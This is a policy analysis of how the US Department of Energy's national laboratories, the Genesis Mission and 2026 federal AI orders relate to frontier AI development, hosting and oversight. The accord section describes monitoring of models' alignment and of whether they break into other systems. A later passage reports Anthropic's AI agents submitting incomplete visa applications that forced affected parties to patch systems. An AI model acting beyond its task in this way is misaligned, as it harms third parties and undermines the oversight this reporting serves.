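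Amazon's cloud business has pledged up to $50 million in credits over three years. Agencies and their research partners must propose projects to receive them, and Amazon will apply the credits to contracts that the winners already have. The credits will pay for computing time but won't give DOE ownership of any computers.

Even on generous assumptions, these pledges would not give the laboratories a machine that could train frontier models. If all of NVIDIA's $1 billion went to chips at $60,000 each, the price implied by Argonne's plans, it would buy about 17,000, a sixth of the number planned for Solstice. The credits are better suited to running models that are already trained.

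DOE plans to let researchers reach those models through a "Model Access Gateway" on the Genesis Mission's shared platform. A researcher would choose a model and receive a digital key without arranging a separate purchase. In July the department showed the platform in a recorded video, and some in the audience were disappointed not to see it working live, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The 278 research teams that DOE selected that day are to get access to the platform and to industry partners' models.

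### Four kinds of agreement

A memorandum of understanding records what two parties hope to do together, usually without requiring either to pay or deliver anything. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with later agreements to govern specific projects. Oracle's agreement with DOE was explicitly non-binding, according to Jamison.

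Under a commercial licence, such as Livermore's for Claude, the laboratory pays for a service and accepts the developer's terms. The developer can provide the model without agreeing to a joint research plan or handing over the weights. A licence is the quickest way to give thousands of staff access to a model, but the laboratory may lose that access when the contract ends.

A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a binding contract for joint research. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and buildings and can accept money from the company, but cannot pay it. The parties agree in advance who will own inventions and can keep some results confidential for up to five years. In 1997 a group of chip companies led by Intel signed a CRADA with Livermore, Sandia and Berkeley to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very small circuits with light.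 The companies contributed about $250 million. Chipmakers now use the technique to make the processors that train frontier models.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) would suit a project to adapt a frontier model to scientific or classified data, since the developer could contribute weights and engineers while the laboratory supplied data and specialists. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements do not mention a CRADA, though the companies may be doing joint research under one.

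A user-facility agreement lets outsiders use a laboratory's instruments or computers. GE Aerospace, for example, has used Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer to simulate air flow through a new type of jet engine. Researchers who intend to publish usually pay nothing, while a company that wants to keep its results private pays the full cost. An AI developer could use such an agreement to run experiments on a DOE machine. DOE would own the computer, but the developer would normally keep its model.

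All four forms depend on the developer's consent. A developer can let a laboratory adapt its model or even hold the weights, but none of the forms gives DOE the power to demand a model from a developer that refuses.

### Has the work produced measurable results?

The public evidence so far mostly covers how many people have access, as with the February 2025 session and Livermore's licence. Los Alamos reported in August 2025 that staff across the laboratories regularly used OpenAI's models for "hundreds of applications". These figures show the laboratories' interest, but a person with an account may rarely use it, and an application may be anything from checking a paragraph to planning an experiment.

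None of the announcements about Venado, Livermore or the February session reports a measured gain in speed, accuracy or scientific output. Los Alamos credits Venado with "remarkable scientific breakthroughs" in materials, disease treatment and the electricity grid, but says they came in the machine's first year, before the laboratory announced that OpenAI's models were running there. Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI, which supplied the models, predicted on his visit that AI could make breakthroughs in months that once took years.

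The laboratories could measure how much a model helps by giving similar research tasks to scientists with and without one, then comparing how long they took and how many errors they made. This would be better evidence than another count of users. Classification may prevent the laboratories from publishing the results for work on Venado, but Livermore and the Office of Science laboratories could publish results for their open research.

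### Did the laboratories lose Claude?

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic wanted an explicit ban on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes", according to CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic confirmed on 5 March that it had received the formal notice.

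The laboratories were using Anthropic's Claude but had no part in the company's dispute with the Defense Department. Claude was available throughout Lawrence Livermore and at Lawrence Berkeley, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that the Idaho laboratory was trying it for coding and other tasks.

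Because contractors run the laboratories, it was hard to tell which rules applied to them. Trump addressed his order to federal agencies, including DOE. Hegseth declared that no contractor doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The weapons laboratories do some work for the Pentagon, so his statement, taken literally, could have barred their operators from using Claude for anything.

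Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the formal designation affected only uses directly linked to Defense Department contracts. On his reading, it would not have affected most of the laboratories' DOE work. In *Is Claude A Supply Chain Risk?*, an analysis from the law firm Goodwin, Craig (2026) warned that civilian as well as defence contractors might soon be unable to use Claude on government contracts. R&D World's *Can your lab still use Claude?* reported that federally funded laboratories were unsure what they could do and that compliance teams were considering measures such as freezing new uses.

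The dispute put Claude access at Livermore, Berkeley and Idaho at risk, but DOE did not announce an immediate shutdown. An NNSA spokesperson told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor* (Vol. 30 No. 9) that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". There is no clear public record of how the review ended or whether the three laboratories lost access.

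DOE's wider relationship with Anthropic continued. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that the company was among the Genesis Mission's donors in October, a month after a Pentagon official had confirmed that the supply chain designation still stood. By contrast, parts of the Defense Department's National Security Agency lost access in June to Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026).

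Separately from the Pentagon's contract, the government imposed export controls that month on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, citing national security. Anthropic responded by disabling both for all customers, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 13 June in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*. The administration had lifted the restrictions by 1 July, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Any laboratory relying on either model would have needed a substitute for more than two weeks.

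### The risk of depending on a supplier

In both cases the government's own actions put access at risk, so a laboratory can lose a model even if it pays its bills and has a good relationship with the developer. An online service such as Livermore's is especially vulnerable, because the developer can switch it off for everyone within hours. The copy on Venado would keep running if OpenAI withdrew its public service, but Los Alamos would still have to obey a lawful order to stop using it.

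Using several suppliers reduces the risk for routine work. The Treasury moved roughly 100 engineers from Claude to other companies' coding tools, and its spokesman told FedScoop that the change "has proceeded easily" (*NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*). DOE's planned gateway would give researchers a similar choice. Replacing a model on a classified network would take longer, and staff would have to repeat any retraining of the model on weapons data.

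A second supplier does not help if every developer insists on limits that the government rejects. Judging by public descriptions, OpenAI's review of nuclear uses is milder than the bans Anthropic wanted, but both assume that a developer should have some say in how its model is used after delivery. NNSA might one day find such a condition unacceptable for weapons work.

This is a reason for the government to want its own model, though not necessarily to train one. NNSA could buy a permanent copy from a willing developer, with the right to run and retrain it without further permission. It could also use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Either would cost far less than a frontier training run, although the model would gradually fall behind the newest ones.

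## What does the Genesis Mission order, and does it amount to a frontier AI project?

The Genesis Mission does not amount to a frontier AI project. Executive Order 14363, which President Trump signed on 24 November 2025, directs DOE to connect its computers, data and instruments in one platform and use AI on it to speed up research. In the first year, the laboratories trained specialised scientific models and connected commercial models to their machines. A private company, Arcee AI, is to train the programme's most general model, using computing power it has secured itself.

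### What the order requires

*Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) compares the effort to the Manhattan Project "in urgency and ambition" and splits its leadership between two officials. The Secretary of Energy runs the mission within DOE, while the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. The Secretary may choose a senior political appointee to manage the mission day to day. That job went to Darío Gil, DOE's Under Secretary for Science, who announced it to the laboratories in a letter dated the day of the order (Department of Energy, 2025). Gil had spent 22 years at IBM and directed its research worldwide, according to *Darío Gil, el español al frente del mayor programa científico de Trump* (El País, 2026).

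DOE's main task is to build the American Science and Security Platform. As far as practicable, it must provide:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing "capable of supporting large-scale model training, simulation, and inference" (inference means running a finished model)
- AI agents and other software to explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate research tasks
- tools for prediction, simulation and design
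- foundation models for particular scientific fields
- secure access to public, proprietary and synthetic data
- equipment for experiments and manufacturing that AI can help to run

A materials scientist could then use one system to retrieve old measurements, have a model propose new alloys, simulate them on a supercomputer and send the best candidate to a robotic facility.

Companies and universities can take part through cooperative research agreements, user-facility agreements or other contracts, and DOE must write standard versions of these. It must also set policies on trade secrets and on who owns inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. According to MeriTalk, the teams DOE has funded typically own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it. Outside users of the mission's data, models and computers must pass vetting and follow uniform security rules.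 The order also provides for research fellowships at the laboratories.

The order illustrates how far a president can go without Congress. Trump could tell DOE how to organise the computers, data and staff it already had, and invite companies to help. He could not appropriate money, so the order makes its tasks subject to available funds, and a later president could revoke it. The order does not let DOE demand a model from a developer, inspect one or delay its release. The Secretary's annual report to the President must describe any further authority the mission needs, which gives DOE a formal way to ask for such powers.

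### Did DOE meet the deadlines?

| Due | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser at least 20 research challenges | DOE unveiled 26 in February; the date it submitted them is unclear |
| 22 February | Identify available computing, storage and networks | DOE presented a list of systems in March; formal completion unconfirmed |
| 24 March | Choose initial data and models, and plan how to add more data securely | Completion unconfirmed; much of the data still needed work in November |
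| 22 July | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities | Completion unconfirmed |
| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate a first working platform | Met a month early, if a recorded video counts |
| 24 November | Report to the President | DOE issued an anniversary progress report; formal report unconfirmed |

Outsiders can judge only the challenges and the platform with much confidence. The order did not require DOE to publish the computing inventory, the data plan, the review of robotic facilities or the report to the President, so DOE could have completed any of them on time without the public knowing.

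The January deadline was for sending a list of challenges to Kratsios, who then had 30 days to review it and work with other agencies on a longer one. DOE's publication of 26 challenges in February fits that timetable. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in July that other agencies' additions had brought the list to 33, about five months later than the order envisaged.

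DOE could produce its own list of challenges quickly because it had done most of the work before the order. Slides from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) trace the list to 134 ideas that DOE's offices submitted in late 2024, under the previous administration. Reviewers selected 33, nine of them from NNSA, and merged the overlapping ones, leaving 26.

The March list of computers appears in slides from the Department of Energy (2026). The slides cover systems at several laboratories and include a timeline to 2033 that shows Solstice and Equinox. The order also required an account of cloud systems and of computers available through companies, so the slides may not be the inventory it called for.

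Most of the work of preparing the data would have remained even if the data plan had been on time. In FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, published on the anniversary, Gil said that teams had brought hundreds of datasets up to standard but that "a huge amount of effort" remained. A file that anyone can download may still lack the units, labels or instrument settings that a model needs to learn from it.

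The platform deadline was easy to meet. DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability for at least one challenge, and the video it showed on 22 July arguably did so. A video cannot show how well the platform works when hundreds of research teams use it at once. Gil had promised in January to release versions of the platform throughout the year, according to FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*.

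For the anniversary, Gil's office published a progress report and a letter to the research community, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026). The order requires a report that covers measurable scientific advances, publications and prototypes. The required report would be more informative than the counts of partners and projects that DOE has usually given.

### The challenges and the first 297 projects

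Seven of the original 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* argues that the list doesn't match DOE's description of the mission as a push for scientific discovery. Most of the challenges are civilian, but the nuclear and security share is substantial. It reflects the department's structure, since about half of DOE's budget goes to NNSA.

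The July additions brought AI closer to weapons design. According to the White House, the Pentagon and NNSA will combine simulations with AI agents to shorten the time it takes to design, test and certify parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. This goes further than the research support that officials described when OpenAI's models were installed on Venado. NNSA will also use AI to trace nuclear material, or the debris from a detonation, to its source. The civilian additions include work on childhood cancer and a search through more than 150 petabytes of NASA's space data.

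In March 2026, DOE offered $293 million for work on the challenges. It received more than 5,000 proposals and selected 278 projects in July. The October awards brought the total to 297, by the department's count. Twelve of those awards were "Phase II" grants worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. At $60,000 per GPU, the price implied by Argonne's plans, the average Phase II grant would buy about 220 GPUs if the team spent all of it on them.

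The topics are correspondingly specialised. The Department of Energy lists a project by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems to build a digital twin of its planned fusion device. A digital twin is a detailed computer model that tracks a real machine. The University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train biology models. Fermilab will use AI to design chips that survive radiation and extreme cold.

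Gil's newsletter, which the Department of Energy published around the start of September, gives some early results from the laboratories. SLAC reports that its digital twins of a particle accelerator now make predictions over a million times faster, which helps operators adjust the beam. At Brookhaven, AI helped find two biological molecules that capture terbium, a rare earth element. Both results are plausible and useful, but the department selected them, and making one calculation a million times faster speeds up a whole experiment by far less.

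### How much of the $5 billion is new?

The White House has not said how much of its "more than $5 billion" is new money. It called the sum "Federal commitments" and said agencies were contributing research awards, funding opportunities, datasets and facilities. Some of the total may therefore come from existing programmes.

The sums FedScoop attributed to individual agencies in July total about $2 billion. The Pentagon expected to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and planned more than $1.3 billion for fiscal year 2027, which had not yet begun. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research at universities, announced more than $400 million for 20 testbeds and $100 million for datasets that AI can use.

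DOE's own share also depends on Congress. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office in 2027, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft in November set a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices. Even if DOE spent all of that on chips at $60,000 each, it could buy fewer than 8,000, compared with the 100,000 planned for Solstice.

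Gil told FedScoop that month that a lack of money was limiting the mission's impact. He called it a "decade-long endeavor" that could not reach its intended scale without Congress.

### What became of the Scientific Superintelligence Lab?

At about the time of the order, DOE was also planning a Scientific Superintelligence (SSI) Lab. The plans on DOE's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office* page, as it stood in November 2025, were much more modest than the frontier project the name suggests. The name predates by many months the federal instruction to call AI "Super Intelligence".

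The lab was to collect data from the 17 laboratories, train open-source foundation models in fields where DOE had unique data, and explore building an automated research facility. It would also share data and write papers with AI developers. The page listed four people, led by Ritankar Das, the department's chief technology officer for AI, who had founded a company that built AI businesses for particular industries. The page's contact details still contained placeholder text, "The Office of Placeholder".

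It is unclear what became of the lab, which the executive order does not mention. The Genesis Mission has taken up all of the lab's aims with far more money and people. DOE may have absorbed the lab or dropped the name. The lab's published plans did not include a general-purpose superintelligent system.

### Does "large-scale model training" mean frontier training?

The order requires the platform's computers to be capable of "large-scale model training". This requirement does not oblige DOE to train a particular model, and it sets no minimum model size. Elsewhere, the order defines the purpose more specifically as using federal data "to train scientific foundation models and create AI agents". The order does not mention frontier models or artificial general intelligence.

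The order's wording is still loose enough to support a frontier project. DOE could cite it to justify a machine on the scale of Solstice, which could train a general-purpose model as well as a scientific one. The obstacles would be money, chips and people.

Gil has described the purpose in similar terms. "It's AI for something — for science, for engineering," he told FedScoop in February, complaining that discussion of the mission focused too much on AI. The White House's July announcement mentions "frontier AI" only as something to combine with chip manufacturing data to improve microelectronics.

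### What the laboratories are training

Many of the mission's models are surrogates, which imitate slow simulations. Researchers run a full simulation many times with different settings, then train a neural network to predict its results. On The POWER Podcast, Gil said surrogates for fusion research give answers thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than the original programs. Brookhaven is building one called Grid FM that makes power-flow calculations for the electricity grid 100 times faster. A surrogate is generally reliable only in conditions similar to those in its training data, and one that predicts plasma behaviour cannot write code or plan a cyberattack.

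*Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis from the Washington think tank IFP, concludes from DOE's descriptions that off-the-shelf language models will not be enough and that many of the challenges need custom models. This gives the laboratories a good reason to train models, but not to train a rival to GPT or Claude.

The general-purpose abilities mostly come from developers. Researchers at Oak Ridge connected Google's AlphaEvolve to the Frontier supercomputer, according to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*. AlphaEvolve writes variations of existing code, and the researchers test whether they run faster and still give correct answers. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, said this cut some jobs from months or even years to days. In October DOE released Genesis Agent Skills, which contains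 no new model but packages instructions and workflows that help AI coding tools do scientific work (ExecutiveGov, *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research*, 2026).

Genesis-Science-1, or GS1, comes closest to a general-purpose model. DOE and Arcee announced it in July as a language model that can take a computing project from plan to report, for instance by modernising old code or restarting a failed simulation. Arcee AI (2026) says it will secure the computing power, curate the training data and train the model. The laboratories will supply scientific material, set realistic tasks and judge the results. People will have to approve decisions about safety, security and publication, and GS1 will not have blanket access to DOE's systems.

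GS1 would therefore give the laboratories practice in preparing data and evaluating a language model, but little in running large-scale training. It may also fall well short of the frontier. Arcee AI's earlier model, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters by the company's account, and uses only some of them for each word it processes. The lapsed Department of Energy AI Act would have automatically counted a model as frontier AI only if it had more than a trillion parameters. But GS1 could be larger than Trinity Large, and parameter counts are a crude guide to ability.

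GS1 also differs from the guarded project that Aschenbrenner or Harris and Harris had in mind because DOE wants anyone to be able to download and adapt it. In August the Department of Energy (2026) presented GS1 as the first in a class of open-weight models for science and asked companies, universities and research institutions to contribute. The purpose is to give researchers shared tools, and secrecy would hinder that.

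### Where the mission falls among the six degrees

Most of the Genesis Mission's frontier AI work is of the lowest degree, using developers' models. The order does not direct DOE to test those models for danger. A DOE fact sheet describes benchmarks for robustness, scientific validity and safety, but they are for the mission's shared library of scientific models and agents.

NNSA's part of the mission is more likely to adapt models to classified data. Jamison describes it as including classified AI development, and NNSA has said that its cloud for Restricted Data will host some of its first Genesis work. That cloud would be a suitable place to retrain a developer's model on weapons data, though neither statement shows that NNSA has done so.

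The mission falls short of the higher degrees. A laboratory can keep a copy of an open-weight model, but so can anyone else, so the government does not have the control that custody implies. The laboratories are not training a frontier model under the mission. Developers take part by agreement and keep their own staff, computers and products, so they have not become part of a national project.

The platform could still make later steps easier. DOE would have working contracts with developers, staff used to handling large models, and data prepared for training. These would help most with testing and adaptation.

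### Criticisms and Gil's replies

The mission has many goals, and they are hard to measure. At the launch, according to McKenzie (2025), DOE said it aimed to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That target does not appear in the order, and research has no agreed unit of output. DOE has since added a plan to deliver a scientifically useful quantum computer by 2028, and the mission's challenges also include repairing roads and improving veterans' health.

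MeriTalk reported that when Gil and the directors of Fermilab and Argonne were asked in November how they would define success, they declined to pick a single achievement. Gil had told FedScoop in February that a national effort was too large to micromanage. A broad portfolio makes sense for science because nobody knows in advance which projects will work, but it is poor preparation for training a frontier model, which would require committing most of the chips, money and specialists to one system for months.

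Critics also worry about what happens to the rest of American science. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under President Biden, welcomed the $293 million but pointed out that the administration wanted to cut NSF's budget by 55%. That budget is about $8.8 billion in 2026, and the request for 2027 is $4.0 billion (Liu, 2026, *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*). When El País asked Gil in January about earlier cuts and dismissals, he insisted that "Trump believes in science". By then the Senate had passed a law that reversed most of those cuts.

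A more direct complaint is that Gil's own office was diverting research funds to Genesis. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that he disputed this. The overall figures don't show whether he was right. Funding for the Office of Science reached $8.4 billion in 2026, about $160 million more than in 2024. DOE offered $293 million for Genesis projects, which is more than that increase, so some of the money probably came out of other research unless other parts of DOE paid for it.

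The criticism that matters most for frontier AI is that the mission relies on companies. Arcee has a role in GS1, and Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, would provide models to the laboratories. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) noted that the speed Gil promised would require the largest technology companies' AI supercomputers.

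Gil treats this reliance as part of the design. He told FedScoop in November that he had wanted companies, universities and philanthropies involved from the start, and that limited funding was a reason for partnerships. By then the mission's consortium had grown to around 70 organisations. He has also spoken about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers, so he does not see partnerships as a full substitute for public machines.

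GS1 would make the laboratories less dependent on a supplier's goodwill, because its weights will be public. A company would still have to train the next version, unless DOE acquired the computers and staff to do so itself.

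## Which other bodies could host the work instead?

For training a frontier model, the strongest alternative to the laboratories is the developers' own data centres, which already have the chips and the staff. In 2026 the White House left frontier models in those data centres. It put the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that breaks foreign codes and protects military networks, in charge of deciding which models have dangerous hacking abilities, and it chose the Director of National Intelligence to coordinate AI policy. DOE takes part in some of these arrangements, but it leads none of them outside the Genesis Mission.

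### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes it as a scaled-back version of a draft he had been due to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours before the planned signing, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns.

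The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is mainly about cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

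The rest of the process is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building would count. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners" that the government helps select, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not specify whether access means holding the weights or using the model through the developer's service. It states that nothing in this process authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

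The order does not mention DOE. The three departments must consult NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, and can coordinate with other agencies "as appropriate", so DOE could still contribute. But the test measures hacking ability, so the laboratories' knowledge of nuclear weapons is no particular reason for them to run it.

Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that major developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers. The order also came with no new money.

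Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that NSA has too much control, because its director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. She wants outside assessors to check the work and suggests using federally funded research and development centers, which could in principle include DOE's laboratories. But her four examples, among them MITRE's security center and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, all work under Pentagon contracts. She chose them partly because they already work with the agencies running the tests.

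### DOE's part in the national security memorandum

Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in defence and intelligence. It adds to DOE's duties by requiring the Secretary of Energy to use the Genesis Mission to develop ways of applying AI to national security. DOE must also work with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to set up exchanges of data and models, and to help willing companies protect their most advanced AI. That help can include vetting staff, testing defences and improving security at data centres.

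The memorandum also called for a plan, due by 3 September, to give national security agencies enough computing power. The President's science adviser and the budget office were to lead the planning, coordinating with DOE, the Pentagon, NSA and the Director of National Intelligence. The plan should include new high-security computing centres and a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money. The memorandum does not assign the centres to any agency. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), they are meant to "run future AI systems at scale", which suggests running finished models more than training new ones.

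Under the memorandum, agencies should adapt commercial or open-source models, but may train their own where security or the mission makes a commercial one unsuitable. A laboratory could use that exception for work on weapons data, but it would be hard to justify a general-purpose model that competes with a developer's on the same grounds.

Agencies must also make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable a system they depend on or change it without their approval. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* summarises this as a ban on vendors shutting systems down. An agency could comply by holding its own copy of the weights, so the rule favours government custody without requiring it.

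### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The agreement is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

Each company promises four layers of control. It will monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other computer systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess it too. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

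The models stay with the developers throughout. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. A company could presumably hire an auditor whose methods it likes. A DOE laboratory could in principle do the auditing, but the accord gives it no role.

Nobody can enforce the accord for now, though its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies run classified clouds for the government, so an agency could be using a signatory's model on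 the servers of a company outside the accord.

### Who runs the Super Intelligence Force?

On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a committee of officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The other three named leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

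None of the four comes from DOE. Press accounts of the wider membership list the Vice President and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury but no energy official. These published lists are incomplete. Clayton has an indirect link to DOE because the group of agencies he coordinates includes the department's intelligence office.

The Force's charter calls for a review of AI risks and of how companies and agencies report hacks and other incidents, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The Force must then recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Officials told the Journal that industry would remain the main means of managing risk.

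The Force's report, which will also cover what responsibility the government should take for AI, is due 120 days after the announcement, around 1 February 2027. On 17 October Clayton was still describing the Force's priorities. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and the Force was considering requiring developers to report incidents. As an example, he cited 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted to the State Department during testing. He had told the company to help those affected patch their systems and to stop it happening again.

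Under that approach, the government polices models that companies keep. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) states that the Force will not work as an AI research laboratory. The Force's charter allows its work to continue past the deadline or pass to an existing agency. If DOE received those functions, it would gain a coordinating office but no new computers or power over developers.

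Clayton's appointment followed a push by the intelligence agencies for a larger role in evaluating models, after Anthropic's Mythos and others proved better than people at finding flaws in software, according to the Washington Post, as cited in Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ δημιουργεί τη «Super Intelligence Force»*. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed the appointment but said that nobody yet knew whether the role would include setting safety standards or reviewing advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

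### Comparing the possible hosts

The ratings below are rough judgements. They treat the host as the body that would run the site, whoever owns the land.

| Host | Computing | Staff | Secrecy | Legal authority | Political backing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOE's laboratories | Enough for everything short of frontier training | Many scientists with clearances, few people who train frontier models | Strong for documents, unproven for weights | Strong over nuclear secrets, weak over developers | Strong for science, weak for frontier AI |
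| Developers' own sites, under contract or supervision | The most by far | Most of the country's frontier specialists | Weakest against foreign states | Mostly whatever the companies agree to | Strongest |
| Department of Defense | Limited in public view, but the most money to buy more | Many engineers and users, few people who train frontier models | Strong | Strong as a customer, untested as a commander | Strong |
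| Intelligence agencies | Large but undisclosed | Experts in hacking, few people who train frontier models | Strongest | NSA decides which models are covered | Strong and growing |
| A new organisation | None until someone builds it | Would have to recruit everyone | Potentially the best | Depends on Congress | Very little |

Developers lead by a wide margin in computing and staff, and a supervised project at a developer's site could start with the team that trained its last model. Their weakness is security, since Thiergart estimates that most fall well short of the levels meant to stop foreign states.

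The Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War, has a budget many times larger than DOE's. It buys AI from several developers and funds its own contractor-run research centres. It has much experience running secret projects at companies, and its technology chief helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. But there is no public sign that it has a team that could train a frontier model.

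The Pentagon's legal power over AI developers is weaker than it looks. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress must renew periodically, has let presidents put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers, but no court has settled whether it could force a developer to train a model or hand over weights. Being a large customer also gives the Pentagon limited influence, since Anthropic kept its conditions in their dispute despite the Pentagon's pressure.

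The NSA belongs to both the Pentagon and the intelligence community. It has bought large computers for decades, but their size is secret, and machines built for breaking codes may be no better suited to AI training than El Capitan is. Its experts in attacking and defending networks make it the natural place to test a model's hacking ability, and they know from their own work how a foreign intelligence service would try to steal a model's weights.

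However good the security, many people would worry that a spy agency hosting a general-purpose model could use it for mass surveillance. Outsiders would also have trouble checking the agency's work. Liu's complaint that one official both sets and applies the standard would apply even more strongly if NSA ran the model itself.

A new organisation would inherit none of these problems, and it could design its site from the start to resist the most capable spies. Los Alamos was itself a new organisation in 1943. But a new government body would take time to set up, because it would need money from Congress, a site, power, chips and staff. None of the main federal AI directives of 2026 creates one.

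A new organization would differ from a DOE laboratory partly in who owns it. DOE could sponsor a new research center under the same kind of contract it uses at Argonne, which would make the center its eighteenth national laboratory. The Pentagon could also sponsor a center under a similar contract. Supporters of a purpose-built site therefore still have to choose a department to oversee it.

### Why move the work at all?

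The most serious objection to using the laboratories is that the government could direct the AI companies' work at their own sites. Lockheed Martin and many other contractors already do classified work in their own buildings. The government clears the company and the people on the project, sets the rules for the rooms and computers they use, and sends inspectors. A contract with an AI company could also place officials on site and give the government a veto over releases and the right to a copy of the weights.

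The arrangement would keep the computers and the research team together, avoiding a slow and expensive move. NSPM-11 takes a similar approach by having DOE and other agencies bring vetting and security advice to the developers. DOE's experience of guarding secrets could therefore be useful even if no models were moved to a laboratory.

The government can also coerce a company from outside, as it did when it imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. But those controls show only that officials can halt a model's use. Directing a company's research from day to day would require much more cooperation or a much stronger law.

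Supervision also has practical limits. Foreign investment can complicate a company's clearance, and funds from the Gulf states have invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The government usually deals with this by restricting what investors can see or control, as it does for defence contractors. Researchers who could not get a clearance would have to work on something else, as they would if the project moved to Los Alamos.

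Those who favour a move can reply that secrecy or a loss of trust might make supervision at a company unworkable. The strictest proposed security standard requires a completely isolated network, while a data centre that serves millions of customers needs constant internet connections. But a company could build a separate, closed hall on the same campus, and the government could guard it. The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason to construct a new building, but a weaker reason to move the work to a new institution.

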